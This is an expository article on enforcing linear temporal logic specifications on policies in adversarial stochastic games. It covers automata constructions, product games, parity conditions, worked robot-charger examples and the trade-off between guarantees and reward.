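# Enforcing linear temporal logic on learned policies in adversarial stochastic games, and what it costs in reward

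## Stochastic games, temporal logic and what it means to satisfy a formula

A stochastic game is a model of players who act step by step in an environment that also changes at random. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the robot never enters the danger zone" or "the robot returns to its charger again and again". Researchers in control theory, computer science and reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error on numerical rewards) combine the two when they want guarantees about a machine that must deal with both randomness and an opponent. The designer writes the task as an LTL formula and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the formula hold as reliably as possible whatever the opponent does. Often the machine should also earn a reward, for example for working fast, and guaranteeing the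 formula may reduce that reward.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in his 1953 paper *Stochastic Games*. Amir Pnueli brought LTL into computer science in 1977 as a way to specify and verify concurrent programs, and won the 1996 Turing Award for this work (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023, *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*).

### The game and its players

The agent is the player whose policy the designer computes or trains. The adversary tries to make the formula fail. A game between them has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each player, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after the players act.

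In a turn-based game, every state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A robot starts at an entrance and has two actions. "Go down" takes it to a charging station with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Go up" always takes it to the station, but with probability 0.1 it gets stuck there permanently. If the robot is not stuck, the adversary moves next and can either switch it off, after which the robot can switch itself on again, or push it to a workspace. In the workspace, the robot can work or return to the station, but it cannot charge.

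In a game with simultaneous moves, both players choose their actions at the same time in every state, and the transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ depends on the state $s$, the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$. Turn-based games are the special case in which at most one player has more than one available action in any given state.

A stochastic game in which the adversary has no choices is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, with one decision-maker and chance. In the turn-based game, this means that no state belongs to the adversary; with simultaneous moves, it means that the adversary has only one action in each state. The game also reduces to an MDP if the adversary follows a fixed rule. If it plays $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$, the agent faces the transition probabilities $\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,P(s'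 \mid s,a,b)$, which look like ordinary randomness. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this reduction is exact when the adversary is frozen but fails when the adversary is also learning, because the probabilities then shift during training.

### Policies, memory and the probability of a run

A policy maps the history so far to an action or a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy also keeps an internal mode from a finite set, updates it as states are visited, and picks each action based on the mode and the current state. For example, a robot that has to alternate between two rooms joined by a corridor needs one bit of memory to record which room comes next. Finite memory is always enough for LTL specifications in finite turn-based games, because a finite automaton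 can track everything in the history that matters to the formula.

Once both policies are fixed, only chance is left, and the game becomes a Markov chain. For memoryless policies $\mu$ (agent) and $\nu$ (adversary) its transition probabilities are

$$P^{\mu\nu}(s,s') = \sum_a \sum_b \mu(a \mid s)\,\nu(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The same construction works with finite memory, on states paired with the players' modes. A run is an infinite sequence of states. The probability of any finite prefix is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and these products determine the probabilities of sets of infinite runs. For example, if the robot keeps choosing "go down", the chance that it is still at the entrance after $k$ attempts is $0.1^k$, so the probability that it never leaves is zero.

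### Linear temporal logic

The building blocks of an LTL formula are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "danger" or "charging". A labelling lists the propositions that hold in each state, and so every run produces a trace, the sequence of its labels. The formula and the labelling together make up the specification. Besides the usual "and", "or" and "not", LTL has temporal operators:

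- $X\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds from the next step on the trace.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds at some step, now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
- $F\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates $\text{true}\,U\,\varphi$.
- $G\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step. It abbreviates $\neg F \neg\varphi$.

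Here "$\varphi$ holds at step $k$" means that the rest of the trace, starting from step $k$, satisfies $\varphi$. This definition also gives nested operators their meaning. For example, $GF\,\text{charging}$ means that at every step the robot is charging or will charge later, so it charges infinitely often. $FG\,\text{stay}$ means that from some step onward, "stay" holds at every step.

| Formula | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it | Class | What a finite prefix can settle |
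|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{up} \wedge X\,\text{up}$ | up, up, then anything | up, down, then anything | finitary | satisfaction and violation |
| $G\,\neg\text{danger}$ (always not danger) | road, road, road, and so on forever | road, road, danger, then anything | safety | violation only |
| $F\,\text{goal}$ (eventually goal) | road, road, goal, then anything | road, road, road, and so on forever | guarantee | satisfaction only |
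| $GF\,\text{charging}$ (again and again charging) | charging, road, charging, road, alternating forever | charging, charging, then road forever | recurrence | neither |
| $FG\,\text{stay}$ (from some point on, stay) | road, stay, road, then stay forever | stay, road, stay, road, alternating forever | persistence | neither |

$GF$ and $FG$ are easy to mix up. A robot that shuttles forever between charger and workspace satisfies $GF\,\text{charging}$ but violates $FG\,\text{charging}$. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write standard reinforcement-learning exercises as formulas of this kind: Cart-Pole (keep a pole balanced on a cart) is $G\,\text{up}$, Mountain-Car (get a car up to its goal) is $F\,\text{goal}$, and Pendulum-Swing-Up is $FG\,\text{up}$.

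The class names in the table come from Zohar Manna and Pnueli, who laid out the classification in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990) and related work. A formula is finitary if there is a horizon $H$ such that the first $H$ steps always decide the matter. For the other classes, Esparza and colleagues give definitions in terms of a set $L$ of finite sequences, which one can think of as the "good" prefixes:

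- Safety: a trace satisfies the property exactly when all its finite prefixes are in $L$. For $G\,\neg\text{danger}$, $L$ contains the sequences without danger.
- Guarantee: at least one prefix is in $L$. For $F\,\text{goal}$, $L$ contains the sequences in which the goal has appeared.
- Recurrence: infinitely many prefixes are in $L$. For $GF\,\text{charging}$, $L$ contains the sequences that end in a charging step.
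- Persistence: all but finitely many prefixes are in $L$. For $FG\,\text{stay}$, $L$ contains the sequences that end in "stay".

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee. Obligation properties combine safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or", and reactivity properties combine recurrence and persistence properties in the same way. Reactivity covers everything that LTL can express, because every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses of the form $GF\varphi \vee FG\psi$, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ concern only the past.

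A coarser division separates safety ("something bad never happens") from liveness ("something good eventually happens or keeps happening"). No finite prefix can refute a liveness property, because every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. $F\,\text{goal}$, $GF\,\text{charging}$ and $FG\,\text{stay}$ are all liveness properties. Many useful specifications mix the two kinds, and *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, $\neg\text{danger}\,U\,\text{goal}$ combines the safety property "no danger before the goal", which a robot can satisfy without ever reaching the goal, with the liveness property $F\,\text{goal}$.

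This division matters in practice when monitoring a running policy. A monitor that reads the trace step by step can catch a safety violation when it happens, but, as *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes, no finite trace can show conclusively that a liveness property has failed. For example, a robot that has not charged for a million steps may still charge later. Yang and colleagues relate the same classes to what an agent can reliably learn from finitely many samples.

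### Worst-case probability and the value

With both policies fixed, $\Pr^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi)$ is the probability that a run satisfies the formula $\varphi$. The designer controls only $\mu$. The worst-case satisfaction probability of $\mu$ is therefore the lowest number that any adversary policy can force, $\inf_\nu \Pr^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi)$, and the value of the game is the highest worst-case probability the agent can secure:

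$$\text{value} = \sup_\mu \inf_\nu \Pr\nolimits^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi).$$

In finite turn-based games some policy attains this bound, and one can write max and min.

Suppose the charging robot's specification is $FG\,\text{charging}$. If the robot goes down, it reaches the station with probability 1, but the adversary can push it back out to the workspace every time it returns, so the worst-case probability of satisfying the specification is 0. If it goes up, it gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1, and the adversary cannot move it from there. Otherwise the adversary wins as before. The best policy is therefore to go up, which gives a value of 0.1.

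Bozkurt and colleagues concede that policies built for the worst case can be conservative. They argue that such a policy can do better than its guarantee if the real environment is milder than the optimal adversary, whereas a policy tuned to a mild environment can see its probability of satisfying the formula drop to zero once the environment turns hostile. For example, "Go down" succeeds with probability one against an adversary who never pushes the robot off the charger, but that probability drops to zero against a hostile one.

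When players move simultaneously, there may be no best policy. *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2022) discusses a game in which the agent wants to visit a target infinitely often. In each round, both players choose "wait" or "act". If both wait, nothing happens. If exactly one acts, the game visits the target and comes back. If both act, the game falls into a trap and the agent loses. If the agent always waits, the adversary can wait too, and the target is never visited. If the agent acts with some fixed positive probability, the adversary can act every round, and eventually both act at once. So every memoryless policy has worst-case probability 0. But the agent can act with a small probability $\varepsilon_1$ until the first visit to the target, with a smaller $\varepsilon_2$ until the second, and so on. The risk of the trap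 in stage $k$ is at most $\varepsilon_k$, and the agent can make the sum of these probabilities as small as desired. The value of the game is therefore 1, but no policy attains it, and getting close requires infinite memory.

### Sure, almost-sure and threshold satisfaction

A policy can satisfy a formula surely, almost surely, or with a probability that meets a given threshold. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin at every step and the specification is $F\,\text{heads}$. The probability of no heads in $k$ flips is $2^{-k}$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so the formula holds almost surely, meaning with probability one. It does not hold surely, which would require it to hold on every possible run, because tails forever is a possible run even though its probability is zero. If the specification instead requires heads within the first three flips, the probability of satisfying it is $1 -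 1/8 = 0.875$, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. In a game, the agent's policy has to meet the chosen standard against every adversary policy.

Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, give the example of a sender who repeats a message over a lossy network until it arrives. Delivery is almost sure but not sure. Sure satisfaction treats chance as a second adversary, and they associate it with critical requirements, while almost-sure satisfaction is the usual standard for good performance in a random environment. In a finite turn-based game, whether the agent can satisfy a formula surely or almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible. Meeting a threshold such as 0.9 generally depends on the transition probabilities as well, which matters to a designer who has to estimate them.

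A game can also have value 1 without having a policy that succeeds with probability one, as the wait-or-act game shows. For LTL specifications in MDPs and turn-based games, value 1 does guarantee such a policy, a known result that *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) restates.

### What the adversary sees

The definition of the value lets the adversary respond to the agent's policy, since the infimum over $\nu$ comes after the choice of $\mu$. This does not lower the value the agent can guarantee as long as both players may randomise and use the full history, because $\sup_\mu \inf_\nu$ and $\inf_\nu \sup_\mu$ are then equal by a theorem of Donald Martin, which Bordais and colleagues rely on.

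Showing the adversary the agent's current action, however, can lower the value. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to advance one cell while an attacker tampers with its controls. In a slightly altered version, each player picks "move" or "stay", and the robot advances whenever the two picks match. (In the original, an attacker who always picks "stay" could block the robot.) If the agent's policy is deterministic, an adversary who knows it picks the opposite every time and the robot never advances. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, knowing the policy does not help the adversary, because the picks match with probability 1/2 whatever the adversary does, and the robot advances almost surely. If the adversary sees the outcome of each toss before picking, it can block the robot every time, and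 the value falls from 1 to 0.

In turn-based models, whoever moves next sees the state that the last action led to. In training against a learned adversary, whether the adversary sees the agent's action can depend on how the code is written. Garrido-Merchán observes that whether one should expect the trained agent to be deterministic or to randomise depends on whether the adversary's network receives the agent's action as an input.

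### Formulas and rewards

A reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each step $t$, and there are two common ways to add these numbers up over an infinite run. The discounted return is $\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$ with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The average reward, or mean payoff, is the long-run reward per step,

$$\liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right].$$

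According to *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014), Shapley's original paper considered discounted sums, or equivalently games that stop with some probability after each step, and Gillette later introduced the average-reward version.

Designers turn to formulas mainly because good reward functions are hard to write. Yang and colleagues describe LTL as a way to lighten that burden, and Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of the 2024 paper, say that an explicit and unambiguous task description avoids a mismatch between the intended and specified objectives. But a formula doesn't measure how quickly or efficiently a task is done, so many designers also keep a reward, and the two can conflict. One visit to a danger zone permanently violates $G\,\neg\text{danger}$, yet it leaves the average reward unchanged if the robot gets out and carries on as before.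 Conversely, a robot that reaches its goal only at step 50 fully satisfies $F\,\text{goal}$, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 at that step adds only about 0.005 to the discounted return. The conflict is most direct when satisfying the formula takes time away from collecting reward. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step of work and 0 for charging, and the reward function ignores its battery, the best average reward is 1, from a policy that never charges and so violates $GF\,\text{charging}$ on every run. A policy that spends one step in a hundred charging satisfies the formula on every run and has an average reward of 0.99.

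## Turning a formula into an automaton and a product game

Whether a run satisfies $GF\,\text{charging}$ depends on the whole infinite run, but a policy has to choose each action after seeing only a finite part of it. Designers therefore translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace one label at a time and stores in its state whatever about the past affects whether the formula holds. Running the automaton alongside the original game gives a larger game, the product game. There the formula becomes a condition on which states a run visits infinitely often, and algorithms that compute or learn policies can use that condition in place of the formula.

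### From the formula to a parity automaton

A deterministic parity automaton has a finite set $Q$ of states, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ and a colouring $C$. When it reads a label $\ell$ in state $q$, it moves to state $\delta(q,\ell)$, and this transition has the integer colour $C(q,\ell)$. A trace therefore produces exactly one infinite sequence of colours. The automaton accepts the trace if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. Some authors require it to be even instead, and adding 1 to every colour converts one convention into the other.

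Odd colours mark good events, even colours mark bad ones, and a larger colour overrides all smaller ones. One state is enough for $GF\,\text{charging}$, with colour 1 for charging steps and colour 0 for all others. If the robot charges infinitely often, the largest recurring colour is 1, however rare the charging is. One state is also enough for $FG\,\text{stay}$, with colour 1 for steps where "stay" holds and colour 2 for steps where it fails. Because 2 overrides 1, the trace passes only if the failures eventually stop.

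Other formulas need several states. For $G\,\neg\text{danger}$, the automaton stays in a "safe so far" state with colour 1 until the first danger, then moves to a trap with colour 0. The formula $GF\,\text{A} \wedge GF\,\text{B}$, for a robot that must keep returning to two different rooms, needs two states, "waiting for A" and "waiting for B". The automaton switches to "waiting for B" when the robot enters A, and back to "waiting for A" when it enters B. The switch back has colour 1 and every other transition has colour 0, so the largest recurring colour is 1 exactly when the robot completes infinitely many rounds.

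### The synchronised product

A state of the product game is a pair $\langle s,q\rangle$ of a game state and an automaton state. The product starts in $\langle s_0,q_0\rangle$, and whoever moves in $s$ also moves in $\langle s,q\rangle$, with the same actions. Bozkurt and colleagues define its transition probabilities for turn-based games as

$$P^\times(\langle s',q'\rangle \mid \langle s,q\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

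where $L(s)$ is the label of $s$. The game half of the pair moves at random as before, and the automaton half follows without any randomness of its own. With simultaneous moves, $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ takes the place of $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and nothing else changes. Each product state inherits the colour of the automaton transition that starts there, $C^\times(\langle s,q\rangle) = C(q, L(s))$.

In the formula above, the automaton reads the label of the state the game is leaving, but Bozkurt and colleagues' verbal explanation has it read the label of the state the game enters, $\delta(q, L(s'))$. With the start state $\langle s_0,q_0\rangle$, that version would skip the first label, and a run that began in danger could pass as safe. Their worked example follows the formula.

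The product is correct if a run of the original game satisfies the formula exactly when the corresponding product run has an odd largest recurring colour. To prove this equivalence, take a run $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ and define $q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, L(s_t))$ for every $t$. Because the automaton is deterministic, this gives one sequence of automaton states and hence one product run, $\langle s_0,q_0\rangle\langle s_1,q_1\rangle\ldots$, and dropping the second components gives back the original run. At step $t$, the product run and the automaton's transition both have colour $C(q_t, L(s_t))$, so the product run meets the parity condition exactly when the automaton accepts the trace. By construction, the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

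Every product transition that can occur has the same probability as the corresponding game transition, so corresponding finite prefixes are equally likely, and so are corresponding sets of infinite runs. For any pair of corresponding policies, the probability of satisfying the formula in the original game therefore equals the probability of meeting the parity condition in the product. The worst-case satisfaction probabilities and the value are also the same in both games.

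A memoryless policy in the product becomes a finite-memory policy in the original game, with the automaton states as its modes. The agent starts in mode $q_0$. In state $s$ and mode $q$, it plays the action that the product policy assigns to $\langle s,q\rangle$, then updates its mode to $\delta(q, L(s))$. For the robot with two rooms joined by a corridor, the product contains the corridor twice, once with "waiting for A" and once with "waiting for B". A memoryless product policy can turn left in one copy and right in the other, which gives the robot the one bit of memory the task requires.

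In finite turn-based stochastic parity games, both players have optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless, a known result cited in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The agent therefore never needs more modes than the automaton has states. When players move simultaneously, the construction is still correct, but an optimal policy may not exist, as in the wait-or-act game.

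### The charger example in full

Return to the robot that starts at an entrance and wants to reach its charging station. Bozkurt and colleagues give it the specification

$$\varphi = (FG\,\text{working} \wedge GF\,\text{charging}) \vee FG\,\text{charging}.$$

From some point on, the robot must either work at every step and charge infinitely often, or charge at every step. "Working" and "charging" both hold when the robot is switched on at the charger. Only "charging" holds when it is off or stuck, only "working" holds in the workspace, and neither holds at the entrance. When the robot is on and at the charger, the adversary picks "turn off" or "move" (to the workspace), and the robot then comes back.

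An automaton with two states can check this formula:

| Label read | In $q_0$ | In $q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| charging and working | colour 1, stay in $q_0$ | colour 1, stay in $q_1$ |
| working only | colour 0, stay in $q_0$ | colour 2, go to $q_0$ |
| charging only | colour 2, go to $q_1$ | colour 1, stay in $q_1$ |
| neither | colour 2, stay in $q_0$ | colour 2, go to $q_0$ |

The automaton checks the first half of the formula in $q_0$ and the second half in $q_1$. In $q_0$, a step without work has colour 2. In $q_1$, a step without charging has colour 2. An accepted trace can contain only finitely many steps of colour 2, so it must settle in one of the two states. If the trace settles in $q_0$, the robot works at every step from then on, and colour 1 recurs only if the robot also charges infinitely often. If the trace settles in $q_1$, the robot charges at every step from then on.

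The product has nine reachable states. Their colours match those in the diagram for this game in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024).

| Product state | Who moves | Colour | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance, $q_0$ | agent | 2 | go down: On, $q_0$ (0.9) or Entrance, $q_0$ (0.1); go up: On, $q_0$ (0.9) or Stuck, $q_0$ (0.1) |
| Stuck, $q_0$ | agent | 2 | Stuck, $q_1$ |
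| Stuck, $q_1$ | agent | 1 | Stuck, $q_1$ |
| On, $q_0$ | adversary | 1 | turn off: Off, $q_0$; move: Workspace, $q_0$ |
| On, $q_1$ | adversary | 1 | turn off: Off, $q_1$; move: Workspace, $q_1$ |
| Off, $q_0$ | agent | 2 | On, $q_1$ |
| Off, $q_1$ | agent | 1 | On, $q_1$ |
| Workspace, $q_0$ | agent | 0 | On, $q_0$ |
| Workspace, $q_1$ | agent | 2 | On, $q_0$ |

Suppose first that the adversary plays a deterministic memoryless policy in the original game, so it does the same thing whenever the robot is on and at the charger. If the adversary always turns the robot off, the robot alternates between On and Off and charges at every step, which satisfies $FG\,\text{charging}$. If the adversary always moves the robot, the robot alternates between the charger and the workspace, working at every step and charging at every second one, which satisfies the other half of the formula. Either way, the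 agent wins with probability one by choosing "go down".

In the product, the adversary can choose differently in (On, $q_0$) and (On, $q_1$), which gives it four deterministic memoryless policies. The robot first arrives in (On, $q_0$).

| In On, $q_0$ | In On, $q_1$ | Colours that recur | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn off | turn off | 1 | formula holds |
| move | move | 0 and 1 | formula holds |
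| move | turn off | 0 and 1 (never reaches $q_1$) | formula holds |
| turn off | move | 1 and 2 | formula fails |

With the policy in the last row, the product cycles through (On, $q_0$), (Off, $q_0$), (On, $q_1$) and (Workspace, $q_1$), with colours 1, 2, 1, 2. The largest is 2, which is even, so the adversary wins. (The preprint by Bozkurt and colleagues gives the largest colour as 3 and calls it even. The journal version has 2.) In the original game, the adversary alternates between "turn off" and "move". Once in every round the robot fails to work, and once it fails to charge, so neither half of the formula ever holds.

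Only deterministic adversaries need this memory. An adversary that tosses a coin at each visit to the charger is memoryless, but with probability one it picks both actions infinitely often, which violates the formula as alternating does.

So the robot has lost once it is on and at the charger, as with the simpler specification $FG\,\text{charging}$. The best policy is still to go up, and the value is still 0.1. A designer who tested "go down" only against deterministic adversaries that see only the robot's state would measure a 100% success rate, even though the policy's worst-case probability of success is zero. Letting the adversary also see the automaton's state is enough to expose the problem.

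### Büchi, Rabin and parity conditions

A Büchi automaton has the simplest acceptance condition, which requires a run to take accepting transitions infinitely often. It uses only the colours 0 and 1. Deterministic Büchi automata can express safety properties, guarantee properties and recurrence properties such as $GF\,\text{charging}$, but not $FG\,\text{stay}$.

To see why, suppose that a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy $FG\,\text{stay}$. If it reads "stay" repeatedly, it must eventually take an accepting transition, because "stay" forever satisfies the formula. If it then reads one "road" step and returns to "stay", it must eventually take another accepting transition for the same reason. Inserting a "road" step after each of these accepting transitions gives a trace with infinitely many accepting transitions and infinitely many "road" steps. The automaton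 accepts that trace, although it violates $FG\,\text{stay}$.

Designers can get around this limit by allowing more colours or choices. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions available for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices leads to an accepting run. Nondeterministic Büchi automata can express every LTL formula, but someone has to make the choices during play. According to *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017), algorithms for model checking (verifying a finished system) can work directly on the nondeterministic automaton, but algorithms for synthesis and control cannot.

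A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs $(B_i, G_i)$ of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions from $G_i$ infinitely often and transitions from $B_i$ only finitely often. Every parity condition can be written as a Rabin condition with one pair for each odd colour $k$, where $G$ contains the transitions of colour $k$ and $B$ contains those with larger colours. The charger's automaton has one odd colour, so it has one pair. Deterministic Rabin and deterministic parity automata can both express all of LTL.

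Parity conditions have an advantage over Rabin conditions in games. The adversary wants the acceptance condition to fail, and the failure of a parity condition is also a parity condition, with every colour raised by one. This symmetry helps explain why neither player needs extra memory in the product. The failure of a Rabin condition is a Streett condition, and an adversary facing several Rabin pairs may need memory even in the product. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) used Rabin automata for learning in turn-based games. Bozkurt and colleagues, who call this their preliminary work, acknowledge that its method is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy when there is more than one pair, and they moved to parity automata.

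Limit-deterministic Büchi automata allow choices only early in a run. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines them as having two parts. The initial part contains no accepting states, and the automaton can jump from it to the accepting part without reading a label. After the jump, it has no more choices and cannot return. These automata can express all of LTL while keeping the simple Büchi condition, which is easy to turn into rewards.

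| Automaton | Expresses | Worst-case number of states for a formula of length $n$ | Correct product for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi | recurrence properties and simpler ones | doubly exponential, where one exists | MDPs and games |
| Nondeterministic Büchi | all of LTL | exponential | neither, in general |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | all of LTL | doubly exponential | MDPs, with a suitable construction |
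| Deterministic Rabin | all of LTL | doubly exponential | MDPs and games |
| Deterministic parity | all of LTL | doubly exponential | MDPs and games |

The double exponential arises because a deterministic automaton must track sets of possibilities. Suppose a sensor sends a series of $k$-bit messages, then a marker, then one last message, and the specification requires the last message to repeat an earlier one. An LTL formula can express this by comparing two messages bit by bit, and its length grows roughly with $k^2$. A deterministic automaton needs a different state at the marker for each set of messages that could have occurred, because for any two different sets, some last message is allowed by one and not the other. There are $2^k$ possible messages and therefore $2^{2^k}$ possible sets, so the automaton needs at least 256 states for $k=3$ and about 4.3 billion for $k=5$.

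A standard way to derive the upper bound uses alternating automata, which contain choices for both players and need only about one state per subformula. Boker, Kuperberg and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Succinctness of Alternating Parity Good-for-Games Automata* that making such automata deterministic makes them doubly exponentially larger in general. A larger automaton can also make the product game larger, since the product can have as many as $|S| \cdot |Q|$ states. For example, a game with 10,000 states and an automaton with 256 give a product with up to 2.56 million states. Many formulas that people write by hand need far smaller automata than the worst case, as with the charger example, where two states are enough.

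### Why an early guess fails against an adversary

In the product of an MDP with a limit-deterministic automaton, the automaton's jumps become extra actions for the agent. Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate this in their 2019 paper with the formula $FG\,a \vee FG\,b$. The agent can jump to a part of the automaton that checks for $a$ at every step from then on, or to a part that does the same for $b$. They describe the jump as a guess about the future, which the agent cannot take back in the same episode. An agent that jumps to the $b$ part while still in a state labelled $a$ fails the check, even if it then goes to a state labelled $b$ and stays there. But another policy visits the same states and jumps only after arriving, so the maximum probability of success in the product is still correct.

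This works because the guess does not affect the transition probabilities in an MDP. With probability one, a run under a fixed memoryless policy eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. The agent can wait until it is inside such a set, work out which half of the formula will hold there, and then jump.

Even in MDPs, some automata are unsuitable because their choices depend on future letters. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2019) gives a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of $a$s and $b$s, but only if each choice correctly predicts the next letter. If a fair coin produces the letters, the chance of $k$ correct predictions in a row is $2^{-k}$, so the success probability in the product is 0 even though the condition always holds. The usual constructions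 of limit-deterministic automata avoid this problem.

Against an adversary, those automata can fail as well. Consider the formula

$$GF\,\neg a \;\vee\; FG\,a,$$

The formula "infinitely often not $a$, or from some point on always $a$" is a tautology, because on any trace $a$ fails either infinitely often or only finitely often. In a game where the adversary decides at each step whether $a$ holds and the agent's only actions are the automaton's jumps, every run satisfies the formula, so the true value of the game is 1.

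Now suppose the automaton makes the agent commit to one half of the formula. If the agent commits to $GF\,\neg a$, the adversary makes $a$ hold forever after. If the agent commits to $FG\,a$, the adversary makes $a$ fail at the next step. If the agent never commits, the run stays in the initial part of the automaton, which has no accepting states. The adversary can see the commitment because it is part of the product state, so the agent always loses and the product has value 0. A deterministic parity automaton can avoid this problem by giving colour 3 to steps without $a$ and colour 1 to steps with $a$, so that the largest recurring colour is odd on every run.

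The same failure occurs with useful formulas, not only with the tautology, which a translation tool might recognise and turn into a trivial automaton. Suppose a robot must satisfy $FG\,\text{stay}$, and the adversary can push it off its spot exactly once, at any time, after which the robot returns for good. The formula holds on every run. In the limit-deterministic version, however, the agent must at some point announce that "stay" will hold from then on. The agent loses if it never makes the announcement, and if it does, the adversary can make it lose by pushing just afterwards.

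When the agent makes the automaton's choices, the product can understate the satisfaction probability but never overstate it. If the agent reaches acceptance in the product, the automaton has an accepting run on the trace, so the trace satisfies the formula. A policy with a guarantee of 0.7 in the product therefore has at least that guarantee in the real game, but the search may miss better policies or report that none exists. Hahn and colleagues say they use deterministic parity automata in their paper on games because a strategic opponent can force an automaton with choices to reject a run that it should accept.

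The result also depends on which player makes the automaton's nondeterministic choices. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) gives a small game without chance in which the controller sets a variable $x$ to 0 or 1 on its turns and the environment sets it to 2 on its turns. The specification is $F(x{=}1 \wedge G\,\neg(x{=}0))$, and the controller wins by always playing 1. In the product with a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, however, the environment makes the automaton's choices on its own turns. It can keep the automaton from ever reaching the accepting part, so a state that is winning in the game is losing in the product. Letting the controller make these choices would fix this example, but the tautology shows that this does not work in general.

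### Good-for-games automata

Some automata with choices work against an adversary because their choices never require knowledge of the future. Such automata are called good for games. Boker and colleagues test for this property with a letter game. One player, Adam, picks the labels one at a time, and after each label the other player, Eve, picks one of the available transitions. Eve wins if the automaton should reject the resulting trace or if her transitions form an accepting run. The automaton is good for games if Eve has a strategy that always wins. An automaton that makes her commit to one half of the tautology fails this test, since Adam can wait until she commits and then contradict her choice. Boker and colleagues use the mirror image of that example, with "$a$ infinitely often" and "$a$ finitely often" as the two components.

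*Good for Games Automata* (2019) starts from a different definition, that combining the automaton with a game never changes the winner. The two definitions are equivalent for nondeterministic automata. An agent with a good policy in the original game can follow it while making the automaton's choices as Eve would. The automaton then accepts every run that satisfies the formula, so the product does not understate what the policy achieves. This argument applies to each run separately, so it also holds for probabilities in stochastic games.

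Good-for-games automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones. Boker and colleagues cite a family with $n$ states for which every equivalent deterministic parity automaton needs exponentially many. But a Büchi condition is still not always enough, because a good-for-games automaton can express only what a deterministic automaton with the same type of acceptance condition can. No good-for-games Büchi automaton therefore exists for $FG\,\text{stay}$, and redesigning the limit-deterministic automaton would not solve the problem for the robot that faces a single push.

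Eve may also have to remember more than the automaton's current state. *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (2025) proves that for some good-for-games Büchi automata, no memoryless strategy for resolving the choices works on every trace, even if it can randomise. This is not a problem in a finite turn-based product, because the agent also sees the state of the game, and memoryless policies on pairs of game and automaton states are enough. A bigger practical obstacle is checking whether a given automaton is good for games. The procedure that Boker and colleagues gave for alternating parity automata takes exponential time. Deterministic automata need no such check, and both Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues start from deterministic parity automata when they turn colours into rewards for learning.

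## Computing the best policy when the game is known

When a designer knows every transition probability of the product game, an algorithm can compute the value and a good policy without training. In turn-based games it can find an optimal policy, but a shortcut that works for MDPs gives wrong answers when there is an adversary. When the players move simultaneously, the agent may have to randomise, and in general algorithms can only approximate the value.

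### Why simple policies are enough in turn-based games

Optimal policies in a turn-based parity game can be deterministic and memoryless on the product states. The intuition is that neither randomising nor memory helps the agent. Nobody else moves at the same time, so if the agent mixes two actions, its chance of success is an average of what the two actions give, which can't beat the better one. Only the colours that recur forever count, so two runs that reach the same product state face the same game from there on, whatever colours they saw before.

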